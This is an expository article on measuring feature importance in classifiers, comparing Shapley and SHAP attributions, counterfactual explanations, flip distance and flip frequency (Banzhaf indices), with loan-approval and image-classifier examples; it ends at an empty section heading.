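# Feature Importance Under Perturbation: Class Flips and Shapley Attributions

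## What does it mean for a feature to be important to a classification?

A classifier is a model that assigns cases to classes. A bank may use one to sort loan applications into approvals and refusals. The model works from features, which are separate facts about each case, such as the applicant's income or existing debts. Feature importance is the common name for any measure of how much a feature matters to the result. Researchers have proposed many such measures, and they do not all measure the same thing, because a feature can matter in more than one way.

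When a bank refuses an applicant a loan because its model gave her a low score, she may want to know which features produced the score and which would have changed the decision if they had been different. These questions can have different answers. Her low income might account for most of the gap between her score and a typical applicant's. One small debt might rank near the bottom of the features that produced the score, yet clearing it would have been enough to get her the loan.

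Two kinds of explanation address these questions. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the score. A counterfactual explanation describes a changed application that the model would have approved. In the best-known example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank denied someone a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have offered it had the income been £45,000. This explanation does not rank income against the applicant's other features. Conversely, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* that a feature's large contribution to a prediction does not mean that changing the feature is necessary or sufficient for a different outcome.

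People sometimes read one kind of explanation as if it were the other. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) describe a user who correctly picks out the largest contributions on an importance chart, then wrongly infers that a feature with a negative contribution ought to be increased. They interviewed nine people about a model that scored requests for a higher credit card limit, and showed them an attribution chart, a counterfactual and a curve of how the score varies with one feature. The participants mostly read each explanation correctly. When they wanted information it didn't contain, they often assumed something plausible about how the explanation worked and reasoned from that. The sample was small, and a follow-up with 316 people tested a remedy, so neither study shows how often real borrowers make this mistake.

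### Scores, classes and changes

Write $x$ for the input, which is the list of the applicant's feature values, and $f(x)$ for the score, the number that the model computes from it. The bank compares the score with a threshold $t$. The class $F(x)$ is the label that results:

$$F(x) = 1 \text{ (approve) if } f(x) > t, \qquad F(x) = 0 \text{ (refuse) otherwise.}$$

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the class changes. With only two features, income and savings, each applicant is a point on a graph and the boundary is a line or curve across it, with approvals on one side. If the threshold is 0.5, applicants who score 0.49 and 0.05 are in the same class, although their prospects are probably very different.

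A perturbation is a change of any size to the input. If it moves the input into another class, it causes a flip, and the changed input is called a counterfactual. In *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) also require a counterfactual to be close to the original input and plausible, since one with a negative age, for example, would not be useful.

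A counterfactual is a single point on the other side of the decision boundary, but people tend to infer more from it. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a refused applicant receives a counterfactual with a higher income and a higher account balance. She assumes that even higher figures would also work, and that the advice will still hold when she has followed it and is two years older. Both assumptions are natural, but whether they hold depends on the shape of the boundary around the point. People can also misread what a counterfactual leaves unchanged. Wachter and colleagues note that if a counterfactual changes a person's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the decision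 depended on.

An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, for how much each contributed to the model's output. These contributions are always measured relative to a baseline, which is a reference input or set of inputs. If low income lowered the applicant's score by 0.2, it did so compared with the income in the baseline. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists an input of all zeros, the population average and samples from the training data among the common choices. A middling income gets a negative attribution if the baseline is wealthy applicants and a positive one if it is poor applicants, even though the model and the applicant are the same. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

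### One applicant or all of them

The refused applicant is interested in one prediction, while the bank's risk department may care more about which features matter across all its customers. Researchers call importance for one prediction local and importance across a dataset global. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) warns that a feature can be important locally but not globally, or globally but not locally.

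*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) gives an early example, in which a model uses a horizontal and a vertical coordinate to separate points inside a triangle from points outside it. The two coordinates are equally important over the whole dataset. But near the triangle's horizontal or vertical side, the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate, and both contribute only along the slanted side and at the corners. The global importances are therefore correct for the dataset but misleading for a point near the horizontal or vertical side.

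Averages hide this kind of variation. If a feature raises the score by 0.2 for half the applicants and lowers it by 0.2 for the rest, its average contribution is zero. *LUCID* (2026) argues more generally that quite different local patterns can have the same population average, so the average can't be used to recover the individual patterns. In its example, the importance of temperature and of humidity varies substantially from hour to hour, while the global value for each is constant.

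Some global measures also differ from local ones in what they measure. *Regional Explanations* (2026) starts from a widely used global measure, leave-out-covariates importance (LOCO), which is the predictive accuracy a model loses without a given feature. LOCO depends on the true outcomes, such as which borrowers repaid. An attribution of one applicant's score does not use the true outcome and would be the same even if the model were badly wrong about her. An analyst can go from local to global by collecting attributions over many inputs, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes. Similarly, whether a given change flips the class is a fact about one input, and an analyst can count flips over many inputs.

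### Shapley values and SHAP

The most widely used attributions come from cooperative game theory. In the early 1950s Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint payoff among players who had contributed unequally to it. For a model, the features take the place of the players and the output takes the place of the payoff. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

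Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $S$ runs over every subset that leaves out feature $i$, including the empty one. The value function $v(S)$ assigns a value to the model's output when only the features in $S$ keep their actual values. The difference in the large brackets is therefore what feature $i$ adds when it joins the features in $S$. The fraction weights this difference by how often $S$ occurs when the features are added one at a time in a random order. Of the $n!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ have exactly the features in $S$ before $i$. The Shapley value is thus the feature's average contribution over all orders.

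The formula leaves $v$ open. SHAP, the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, normally uses the expected score when the features in $S$ keep their values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The conditional expectation is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee approximate it by treating the features as independent. In practice, this means holding the features in $S$ at the applicant's values, filling in the others from each baseline input, and averaging the resulting scores. Sarpong and Commey stress that this average and the conditional expectation agree in general only if the features are independent. Suppose $S$ contains only income, and the applicant's income is low. The conditional expectation uses the savings of people with low incomes, while the approximation uses anybody's savings and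 so also scores unlikely applicants with almost no income and very large savings.

The values have a property called completeness, or efficiency: they add up to the applicant's score minus the average score on the baseline,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X')\bigr],$$

where $X'$ is an input from the baseline. The reason is simple. With no features fixed, $v$ is the average baseline score, and with all of them fixed it is $f(x)$. In any one order the contributions are the steps from the one number to the other, so they add up to the whole distance, and averaging over orders does not alter the total.

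In an invented example, the model uses only income and savings, and the baseline is one typical customer, who scores 0.60. The refused applicant scores 0.30. Her income with the typical customer's savings scores 0.45, and her savings with the typical customer's income score 0.55. Changing the typical customer's income to hers lowers the score by 0.15 if income is changed first (from 0.60 to 0.45) and by 0.25 if it is changed second (from 0.55 to 0.30). The Shapley value of income is the average of these changes, −0.20. Changing savings lowers the score by 0.05 if done first and 0.15 if done second, so the Shapley value of savings is −0.10. The two values add up to −0.30, the difference between her score and the typical customer's.

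Her attribution does not depend on the bank's threshold. If the bank had set it at 0.25, it would have approved her, but her attribution would be the same. The SHAP software also works this way by default. According to its documentation, its explainer for tree-based models breaks down the model's raw output, which for a two-class XGBoost model is the logarithm of the odds, so the bars on the chart don't add up to a class or a probability.

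LIME, proposed by Ribeiro and colleagues, switches off parts of the input at random and records the model's score for each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model to these scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as the attribution.

### Where the methods came from

Much of the early work on single predictions was about small changes. Baehrens and colleagues took the gradient of the class probability at the input, which is the rate at which the probability changes as each feature increases slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did much the same for image classifiers and said the result showed which pixels need the least change to affect the class score most. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) made larger changes. They slid a grey square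 across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at every position. For a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, they mapped both the probability of "pomeranian" and the most probable label. Covering the dog's face made the probability drop sharply, and if the ball stayed visible the label became "tennis ball". This one experiment recorded both changes in the score and class flips. The two maps can differ, because covering a region can lower the probability a lot without changing the label.

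Shapley values came into use because changing one feature at a time can make features that matter look irrelevant. A textbook chapter, *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, credits the idea of using them for single predictions to Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. Their example is the expression 1 OR 1. Hiding either value alone leaves the answer at 1, so both look irrelevant and the answer goes unexplained. Considering every subset of the values instead gives each one 1/8. These add up to 1/4, the difference between a certain answer of 1 and the 3/4 chance of a 1 when both values are unknown. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also relied on Shapley's theorem that only this division satisfies completeness and three other conditions: features with equal effects get equal shares, a feature that never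 has an effect gets nothing, and values add when two games are added. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations of the same additive form, and that within this form only Shapley values meet a similar set of conditions.

Counterfactual explanations have a separate ancestry. Wachter and colleagues drew on philosophers' accounts of what would be true in the closest possible world, and they wanted something that a company could give to a member of the public without disclosing how its model works. The nearest earlier work they found in machine learning was by David Martens and Foster Provost, who looked for words to remove from a web page so that a classifier would no longer label it as adult content. To find a counterfactual $x'$ for an input $x$, Wachter and colleagues minimise

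$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x'),$$

where $y'$ is the output they want and $d$ is a measure of distance. They increase $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$. They were frank that much of the technique already existed. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers had been searching for the smallest change to a picture that alters its label, and Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name". The purpose was different, and so were the results, because most attacks change a great many pixels by tiny amounts and an applicant needs to hear about one or two features.

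### A rule with four features

A small rule makes it possible to check claims about importance by hand. Each of four features is either 1 or 0, and the bank approves a loan if

$$x_1 \text{ and } \bigl(x_2 \text{ or } (x_3 \text{ and } x_4)\bigr).$$

We can read $x_1$ as having no loan in default, $x_2$ as owning a home, $x_3$ as having a steady job and $x_4$ as having a guarantor. The rule comes from Albini and colleagues, who embed it in a six-feature example and apply Shapley values to the class instead of the score. The bank approves an applicant for whom all four features equal 1. Each feature has only one other value, so there are four ways to change a single feature.

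| Change | $x_1$ | $x_2$ or ($x_3$ and $x_4$) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | approve |
| $x_1$ becomes 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| $x_2$ becomes 0 | 1 | 1, through $x_3$ and $x_4$ | approve |
| $x_3$ becomes 0 | 1 | 1, through $x_2$ | approve |
| $x_4$ becomes 0 | 1 | 1, through $x_2$ | approve |

Only the change to $x_1$ flips the class. If she loses her home, her job and guarantor still satisfy the rule, and if she loses her job or her guarantor, her home still satisfies it.

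## How far must a feature move before the class flips?

In the four-feature rule, each feature had only one other value, so changing it either flipped the class or didn't. Income can change by a pound or by a hundred thousand, and a large enough rise would get many refused applicants their loan. For a feature like this, one measure of importance is its flip distance, the smallest change to it that flips the class while all the other features stay the same. The shorter the distance, the more important the feature.

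### Linear scores and the choice of units

The distance is easiest to work out for a linear score, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n.$$

If only feature $i$ changes, by an amount $\delta$, the score changes by $w_i\delta$. The applicant reaches the decision boundary when this makes up the gap between her score and the threshold, so $w_i\delta = t - f(x)$. Dividing by $w_i$ and ignoring the sign gives

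$$\text{flip distance of feature } i = \frac{|f(x)-t|}{|w_i|}.$$

A feature with a weight of zero can't flip the class. The gap in the numerator is the same for all of an applicant's features, so the ranking depends only on the weights, and the feature with the largest absolute weight has the shortest flip distance. The weights of a linear score are also its gradient, so ranking features by gradient gives the same order as ranking them by flip distance. SHAP can give a different order because it multiplies each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline average.

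Suppose a bank's score is 0.01 for every £1,000 of income plus 0.04 for every year in the current job, and the threshold is 0.5. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for two years scores 0.38, which is 0.12 short. She needs 0.12/0.01 = 12 more units of income or 0.12/0.04 = 3 more years in the job. Three is less than 12, so time in the job seems more important. But if the bank had recorded income in tens of thousands of pounds, the weight would be 0.1 and the distance 1.2, so income would seem more important. The bank would still make the same decisions, and she would still need either £12,000 or three years. The ranking depends on the units because there is no natural way to compare pounds with years, and a ranking by gradient has the same problem.

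The usual remedy is to compare each change with how much the feature varies among the bank's customers, for example by dividing the change by the feature's standard deviation. Wachter and colleagues suggested the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a customer's value from the median. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, explain that Wachter's group chose this measure because outliers have little effect on it. Another option is to use quantiles and measure each change by the share of customers the applicant would overtake. The table applies these remedies to the example, using invented customer figures.

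| Unit of distance | £12,000 more income | 3 more years in the job | Shorter distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of pounds; years | 12 | 3 | job |
| Tens of thousands of pounds; years | 1.2 | 3 | income |
| Standard deviations (£30,000; 6 years) | 0.4 | 0.5 | income |
| Median absolute deviations (£8,000; 4 years) | 1.5 | 0.75 | job |
| Share of customers overtaken | 36% | 20% | job |

With any of the last three units, it no longer matters whether the bank records income in pounds or thousands of pounds. But the same change can look larger in one unit than in another. Here a few very high earners have inflated the standard deviation of income, so £12,000 looks small when measured in standard deviations.

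These remedies also don't measure how hard a change would be for this applicant. She could instead measure distance by the money, time or effort a change would take. She would have to wait three years to add three years in a job, while she might find a better-paid job in a few months, or might not be able to get one. The difficulty of a change differs from person to person and someone has to estimate it, so a ranking by difficulty describes the applicant's circumstances as well as the model.

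### Where the gradient goes wrong

Most models in use are not linear, but the gradient still gives the slope of the score at the applicant's current values. Dividing the gap by this slope gives an estimate of the flip distance. The estimate is right only if the slope stays the same all the way to the decision boundary.

Suppose a different model adds 0.15 to the score once income reaches £32,000 and otherwise ignores income. An applicant who earns £31,900 and scores 0.38 needs only another £100 to flip the class. But the slope at £31,900 is zero, so the gradient doesn't show that income matters. Models built from decision trees behave like this because their scores move in steps. The gradient can also predict a flip that never happens, if the score rises steeply with income at first and then levels off below the threshold. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and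 Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, add that the gradients of large image classifiers are noisy, so they can misrepresent importance even close to the input.

One solution for smooth scores is DeepFool, an attack on classifiers. It makes the change that would reach the boundary if the score were linear, recalculates the gradient at the new point, and repeats this until the class changes. It can handle curved scores, but it can't start where the score is flat, because the gradient there is zero. Other attacks need only the predicted class and can be used on tree models.

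### Flip distances for groups of features

Flip distance also makes sense for a group of features that may change together. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, call this Robustness-S. For a set of features $S$, they define it as

$$\epsilon_S(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that } F(x+\delta) \neq F(x) \text{ and } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every } i \text{ outside } S.$$

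Here $\delta$ is the list of changes to the features and $\|\delta\|$ is its size. In their experiments, Hsieh and colleagues measure size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If $S$ contains one feature, the joint flip distance is the same as the flip distance defined earlier. For a linear score, the joint flip distance is the gap divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights in $S$. In the loan example, with income in thousands of pounds, income and time in the job have a joint flip distance of about 2.9. The smallest change that flips the class adds about £700 of income and 2.8 years in the job, because each feature moves in proportion to its weight.

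Hsieh and colleagues wanted a way to test explanations without a baseline. The common tests remove the features an explanation picks out, usually by setting them to a baseline value, and record how much the score drops. If the baseline is black, blacking out a black dog changes nothing, however much the classifier relies on the dog. Making a small change to the actual pixels avoids this problem. Units are also less of a problem because all pixels have the same scale.

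Hsieh and colleagues judge a set of supposedly important features by two criteria. If only these features may move, a small change should be enough to flip the class. If these features stay fixed and all the others may move, a flip should take a large change. Adding features to the set never worsens its result on either criterion, so only sets of the same size should be compared. For images, they take the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 45% of the pixels in each ranking, plot the flip distances, and report the area under the curve.

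The same criteria can guide a search for the best set. Trying every set is impractical, because even 20 features have over a million subsets. A greedy search starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever feature improves the flip distance most. It does badly when features matter only in combination. For example, in the four-feature rule, losing only the home or only the job doesn't change the class, but losing both does.

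Hsieh and colleagues therefore developed a variant, Greedy-AS. At each step it samples 5,000 subsets of the features not yet chosen and estimates the flip distance with each subset added. A linear regression on these distances then estimates each feature's average contribution. In the first round these contributions are Banzhaf values, which resemble Shapley values but give every subset equal weight. Greedy-AS adds the best 5% of the features to those already chosen and repeats the process.

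All of this requires flip distances, but computing them exactly for a neural network is intractable. Attacks give an upper bound on the distance, and verification gives a lower bound. If an attack finds a flip at a distance of 3, the true distance is at most 3, because the attack may have missed a nearer flip. If a verification method proves that no change smaller than 2 flips the class, the true distance is at least 2. Hsieh and colleagues used an attack called projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient in many small steps and cancels any change outside $S$ after each step. They judged verification too slow and its bounds often too loose.

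Their figures are therefore upper bounds on the distance to the nearest flip. This is a bigger problem when the important features stay fixed, because an attack that finds only distant flips may have missed a nearer one. When only the important features move, any nearby flip the attack finds is real.

### Testing the rankings

Hsieh and colleagues compared Greedy-AS with other rankings on three classifiers. One recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, one labelled ImageNet photographs, and one sorted questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics with 71% accuracy. They averaged the results over 100 random examples. SHAP and the other methods that need a baseline used zero, which is black in the digit images. The table gives the area under the curve for some of the rankings.

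| Ranking | Digits: important pixels fixed (higher is better) | Digits: only important pixels move (lower is better) | Photographs: important pixels fixed (higher is better) | Photographs: only important pixels move (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.0 | 82.8 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Gradient | 88.0 | 91.7 | 27.1 | 45.5 |
| Counterfactual | 69.9 | 102.8 | 27.1 | 46.1 |
| SHAP | 75.5 | 101.5 | 18.3 | 60.0 |
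| Random | 64.4 | 193.8 | 18.0 | 56.1 |

Greedy-AS came first throughout, including on the text classifier, but on photographs its lead over the gradient and the counterfactual was not statistically significant when only the important pixels moved. Its win is not surprising, because it was designed to do well on these criteria. The gradient also did well, which Hsieh and colleagues suspect is because it needs no baseline. The attack used to measure the distances also follows the gradient, which may have helped. SHAP did no better than a random ranking on the photographs. This is evidence that SHAP with a black baseline is a poor guide to flip distance on this classifier, but it doesn't show that SHAP misdescribed the score.

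The plain greedy search, which picks pixels one at a time for their effect on the flip distance, did little better than chance at finding a group that flips the class easily. On digits, when only the chosen pixels could move, its result was 171.6, compared with 193.8 for a random ranking and 82.8 for Greedy-AS.

Hsieh and colleagues also ran the common deletion test, which removes the top-ranked pixels and records the classifier's remaining output, so lower is better. When they replaced pixels in the digit images with random values, Greedy-AS scored 94 and SHAP 213. With black, SHAP's own baseline, SHAP scored 66 and Greedy-AS 252. Which method scored better therefore depended on the baseline, which supports their argument against tests that rely on one.

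Greedy-AS also picked out parts of the image that methods with a black baseline miss, because those pixels are already black and blacking them out changes nothing. When it searches for the smallest change that would turn the prediction for a 7 into a 9, it highlights the empty space at the upper left, where extra white pixels would close the loop. For a change from 7 to 2, it highlights the lower right, where a 2 has a horizontal stroke.

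The rankings were not very stable, however. Hsieh and colleagues measured how much the set of pixels ranked in the top fifth could change when the digit image changed slightly, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Greedy-AS scored 0.61, SHAP 0.52 and a random ranking 0.85. They think the classifier may be the cause, since a ranking that follows the decision boundary closely will change wherever the boundary is irregular.

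Finally, they ran a user study with 30 sentences and a convenience sample of 30 people with a background in computer science. Each person saw some of the sentences with their correct topics and marked the five to seven most relevant words in each. This produced ten sets of words per sentence, and the researchers treated the most frequently marked words as the right answer. Greedy-AS matched these words best, with a mean average precision of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the gradient, 0.64 for SHAP and 0.25 for a random choice. For the single top word, two other methods did better than Greedy-AS. But the participants marked words that fit the correct topic without knowing which words the classifier used, and the classifier was wrong about 29% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence that people found the chosen words sensible than that those words drove the predictions.

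### EVA and verified changes

Fel and colleagues built a method called EVA to account for flips that an attack might miss. They set a maximum size for the change, and a verification method then calculates lower and upper limits on each class's score that hold for every change up to that size, without trying the changes one by one. If the predicted class's lower limit is above every other class's upper limit, no flip exists within that size. Otherwise, the overlap between the limits shows how far another class might get ahead.

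EVA calculates this overlap once with all pixels free to move and once with a group of pixels fixed. The drop in overlap is the group's importance. Robustness-S searches for the smallest change that produces a flip, whereas EVA fixes the size of the change and measures how strong a flip it might produce.

EVA is much faster than Greedy-AS, which can need more than 50,000 attacks for a single explanation. EVA took 1.3 seconds for 500 digit images, compared with 335 seconds for Greedy-AS. Greedy-AS still scored slightly better on Robustness-S (0.061 against 0.069, where lower is better), which Fel and colleagues attribute to it using the same attack as the test. Full verification was too demanding for ImageNet photographs, so they estimated the limits for most of the network from random samples and lost the guarantee.

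EVA's importances are not exact, even with the guarantee, because the limits can be wider than necessary and a group's importance is the difference between two overlaps that both depend on those limits. On digits, a standard measure of how well the importances predict changes in the score rose from 0.22 to 0.43 with a tighter verification method.

### When the nearest flip is an adversarial example

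The smallest change that flips the class may make no sense as a reason for the prediction. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Attackers find these inputs with the same kind of search that produces counterfactuals, so a short flip distance might only show where the model is easy to fool.

This concern applies to loan data as well as photographs. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual method with two adversarial attacks, one of them DeepFool, in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. They proved that for a linear score the methods give the same answer under suitable settings. They then trained neural networks on a dataset about people's incomes and another about defendants released on bail, and ranked the features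 for each person by how much each method changed them. The average correlation between the counterfactual's ranking and an attack's was between 0.92 and 0.97. However, they used Euclidean distance for every method and allowed every feature to change. Wachter and colleagues recommended a distance that favours changing only a few features, so their counterfactuals might agree less well with the attacks when that distance is used.

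Wachter and colleagues thought adversarial examples differ from counterfactual explanations because they use unsuitable measures of distance and are not realistic inputs. Browne and Swift reject both claims. Attacks that change a single, visible pixel can still fool a classifier, so changing few features is not enough to make an explanation. Adversarial images also work after being printed and photographed, so they can exist in the real world. Browne and Swift think the difference is in what the features mean, since a change in income means something to an applicant in a way that a change in one pixel does not.

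Freiesleben (2020) argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that the two differ mainly in whether the model is wrong. A perfect classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. In his loan example, an applicant gets her loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The number of pets is a meaningful feature and may have a very short flip distance, but it isn't a good reason to lend. His test needs a correct answer to compare with the model's, and for a loan there may not be one, because no one can observe whether an applicant would have repaid if she had owned two more pets.

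A simpler check for tables of data is whether the user would notice the change. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) takes the words the user applies to each feature, such as "low" or "medium" income, and measures the share of changed features whose description changes. If the share is zero, every change is too small to matter in the user's terms. This check catches imperceptible changes, but a change such as two more pets could easily pass.

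One reply to the objection is that the model does respond to the change. If two more pets flip the decision, the number of pets matters to this model, and the bank should want to know. Some adversarial changes may also reflect real patterns. Freiesleben describes a theory that classifiers learn predictive features that people don't use and that small changes can easily disturb. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, similarly prefer an ugly counterfactual that exposes a flaw in the model to a beautiful one that hides it.

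On this reply, a feature can be important without meaning anything to a person or being a good reason for the decision. The reply also leaves open whether the flip is typical of the model. Bender and colleagues warn that the nearest flip may exploit a local quirk in the score that is a poor guide to how the classifier behaves more widely. If a face is already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", a faint change to a mixture of unrelated pixels may be enough to tip it. Bender and colleagues would rather change the mouth clearly and leave everything else alone, even if that is a larger change.

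### Adding a plausibility constraint

The other reply is to accept only realistic counterfactuals. For a loan, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, take this to mean that the changed applicant should resemble people who repaid. For images, researchers usually rely on a generative model, which has learned to produce realistic pictures from a short list of numbers. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, search for a flip by changing these numbers instead of the pixels. They then compare descriptions of the original and changed images to find which features changed most, which turns the counterfactual into an attribution. *CounterFlow* (2026) also uses a generative model, because the nearest input in another class may be very unlike real members of that class.

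A constraint of this kind rules out some of the nearest flips, so it can lengthen the flip distance but never shorten it. The result depends on the generative model and its training data as well as the classifier. If the generator rarely produces a certain kind of face, the search may not find a flip that involves one.

A realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes plausibility as the condition that adversarial images fail, but *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that some adversarial examples are realistic too. Pawelczyk and colleagues found much the same in their tabular data. They compared a counterfactual method with an attack, both using generative models, and the two methods' rankings had an average correlation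 of at least 0.98 for neural networks.

Bender and colleagues devised a test for this. They train a copy of the classifier to imitate the original, starting from different random weights, and check whether each counterfactual also flips the copy. A counterfactual that doesn't probably relies on something peculiar to the original's weights. They applied the test to DiME, an existing method that uses a generative model to keep its images realistic. Of the counterfactuals that flipped the original, 91% also flipped the copy when the task was to change whether a face was smiling, and 64% did when it was to change blond hair. In a third task, they added a copyright tag that tended to appear with smiling faces. DiME flipped the original classifier in 88.5% of its attempts, but only 12% of those flips also flipped the copy.

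Their own method did much better on that task, where all of its flips carried over. It searches on a smoothed imitation of the classifier, so a test with another imitation probably favours it. But the realism constraint did help. On a simple dataset of squares, removing it cut the share of flips that carried over from 96% to 41%.

Zaher and colleagues instead measure the distance between images using the internal features of a network trained to resist attacks, because similarity measured this way tends to be closer to human judgment. Their method starts with a path from the original image to a real example of the target class, then pulls the end of the path back towards the original for as long as the class stays flipped. On pictures of animals, it flipped the class 95% of the time, compared with 98% for REVISE, an older method that compares pixels.

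They also scored whether the changed images landed among real members of the target class (positive) or not (negative). Their method scored 0.74 and REVISE scored −0.48, so a high flip rate doesn't guarantee a meaningful change. The measure relies on a network trained to resist attacks, which probably gives their method some advantage.

None of these methods changes the classifier. Altmeyer and colleagues note that a model can have plausible counterfactuals and still be highly vulnerable to implausible ones. An applicant might see a sensible explanation even though the model would also approve her if she had two more pets. They therefore retrain the model, generating counterfactuals during training and penalising the model when these look unlike real examples of the target class. They also use the unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples that the model must learn to classify correctly.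 In their experiments, this reduced the implausibility of counterfactuals by up to 90% and improved resistance to attacks.

They can also protect a feature people cannot change, such as age. In a small example with debt and age, the retrained model gave age less weight, so age's flip distance grew. But retraining replaces the model, and an applicant the old model refused still needs an explanation of that decision.

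## How often does changing a feature flip the class?

Flip frequency is the share of a set of changes to a feature that flip the class. Flip distance depends only on the nearest flip, so it doesn't show what the class is at other values of the feature.

Analysts have to state which set of replacement values they used, because the flip frequencies depend on it. In the linear example, the applicant gets the loan if she earns more than £42,000 or has been in her job for more than five years. Suppose the bank replaces her income with that of each of its customers in turn, then does the same with her time in the job. If 20% of customers earn more than £42,000 and 60% have been in their jobs for more than five years, the flip frequencies are 20% for income and 60% for time in the job, so time in the job seems more important. Now suppose the bank counts only changes she might manage within a year,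 such as a pay rise of £1,000, £2,000 and so on up to £15,000, or one more year in the job. The three largest of these 15 rises flip the class but the extra year doesn't, so the frequencies are 20% and zero. Income now seems more important, although the model and the applicant are the same.

Researchers designed responsiveness scores for people refused credit. The scores measure how often the class flips across the changes a person could make to a feature. Flip frequency depends on which changes are included, but not on the units in which the bank records the feature.

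### Counting over a dataset

Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, count over the inputs in a dataset $B$. For each input, they look for others in the dataset that differ from it only in feature $i$, and count how many are in the other class. The influence of feature $i$ is the total:

$$\chi_i(B) = \sum_{x \in B}\;\sum_{b:\,(x_{-i},\,b) \in B} \bigl|F(x_{-i}, b) - F(x)\bigr|.$$

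Here $(x_{-i}, b)$ is the input $x$ with the value of feature $i$ replaced by $b$. The classes are 0 and 1, so each term is 1 if the class flips and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing the total by the number of inputs gives the average number of flips per input. If every feature has two values and the dataset contains every combination, each input allows exactly one change to feature $i$, so the average is the fraction of inputs whose class flips when feature $i$ changes.

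The four-feature rule has 16 possible inputs. For each feature, the other three have eight combinations, and the table shows in how many of them changing the feature flips the class.

| Feature | When it decides the class | Combinations | Flip frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (no default) | with a home, or with both a job and a guarantor | 5 of 8 | 5/8 |
| $x_2$ (home) | with no default, and without a job, a guarantor or both | 3 of 8 | 3/8 |
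| $x_3$ (job) | with no default, no home and a guarantor | 1 of 8 | 1/8 |
| $x_4$ (guarantor) | with no default, no home and a job | 1 of 8 | 1/8 |

For the applicant who had all four features, only a default flipped the class. Across all 16 inputs, every feature has some influence, because changing it flips the class for at least one applicant.

These fractions are also Banzhaf indices. John Banzhaf proposed the index in 1965 to measure voting power. It is the share of combinations of the other voters' votes in which one voter decides the result:

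$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

For the rule, $v(S)$ is the class when the features in $S$ equal 1 and the rest equal 0. Unlike the Shapley value, the index gives every subset the same weight. The indices don't satisfy completeness (here they add up to 1.25), so they are not shares of a total. In an ordinary vote, an extra vote in favour never turns a win into a loss, so none of the differences is negative. But a classifier can flip in either direction, so Datta and colleagues take the absolute value.

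The index also treats all combinations as equally likely, which is unrealistic if some features tend to occur together. *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems* (Davila-Pena, Saavedra-Nieves and Casas-Méndez, 2024) extends the measure to features that an analyst has sorted into groups. With two-valued features, the result is the Banzhaf–Owen value, which counts only combinations in which each of the other groups is entirely present or entirely absent. Suppose the bank groups job and guarantor because most guarantors are employers. The influence of having no default then rises from 5/8 to 3/4, and the influence of owning a home falls from 3/8 to 1/4.

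### Two theorems about flip counting

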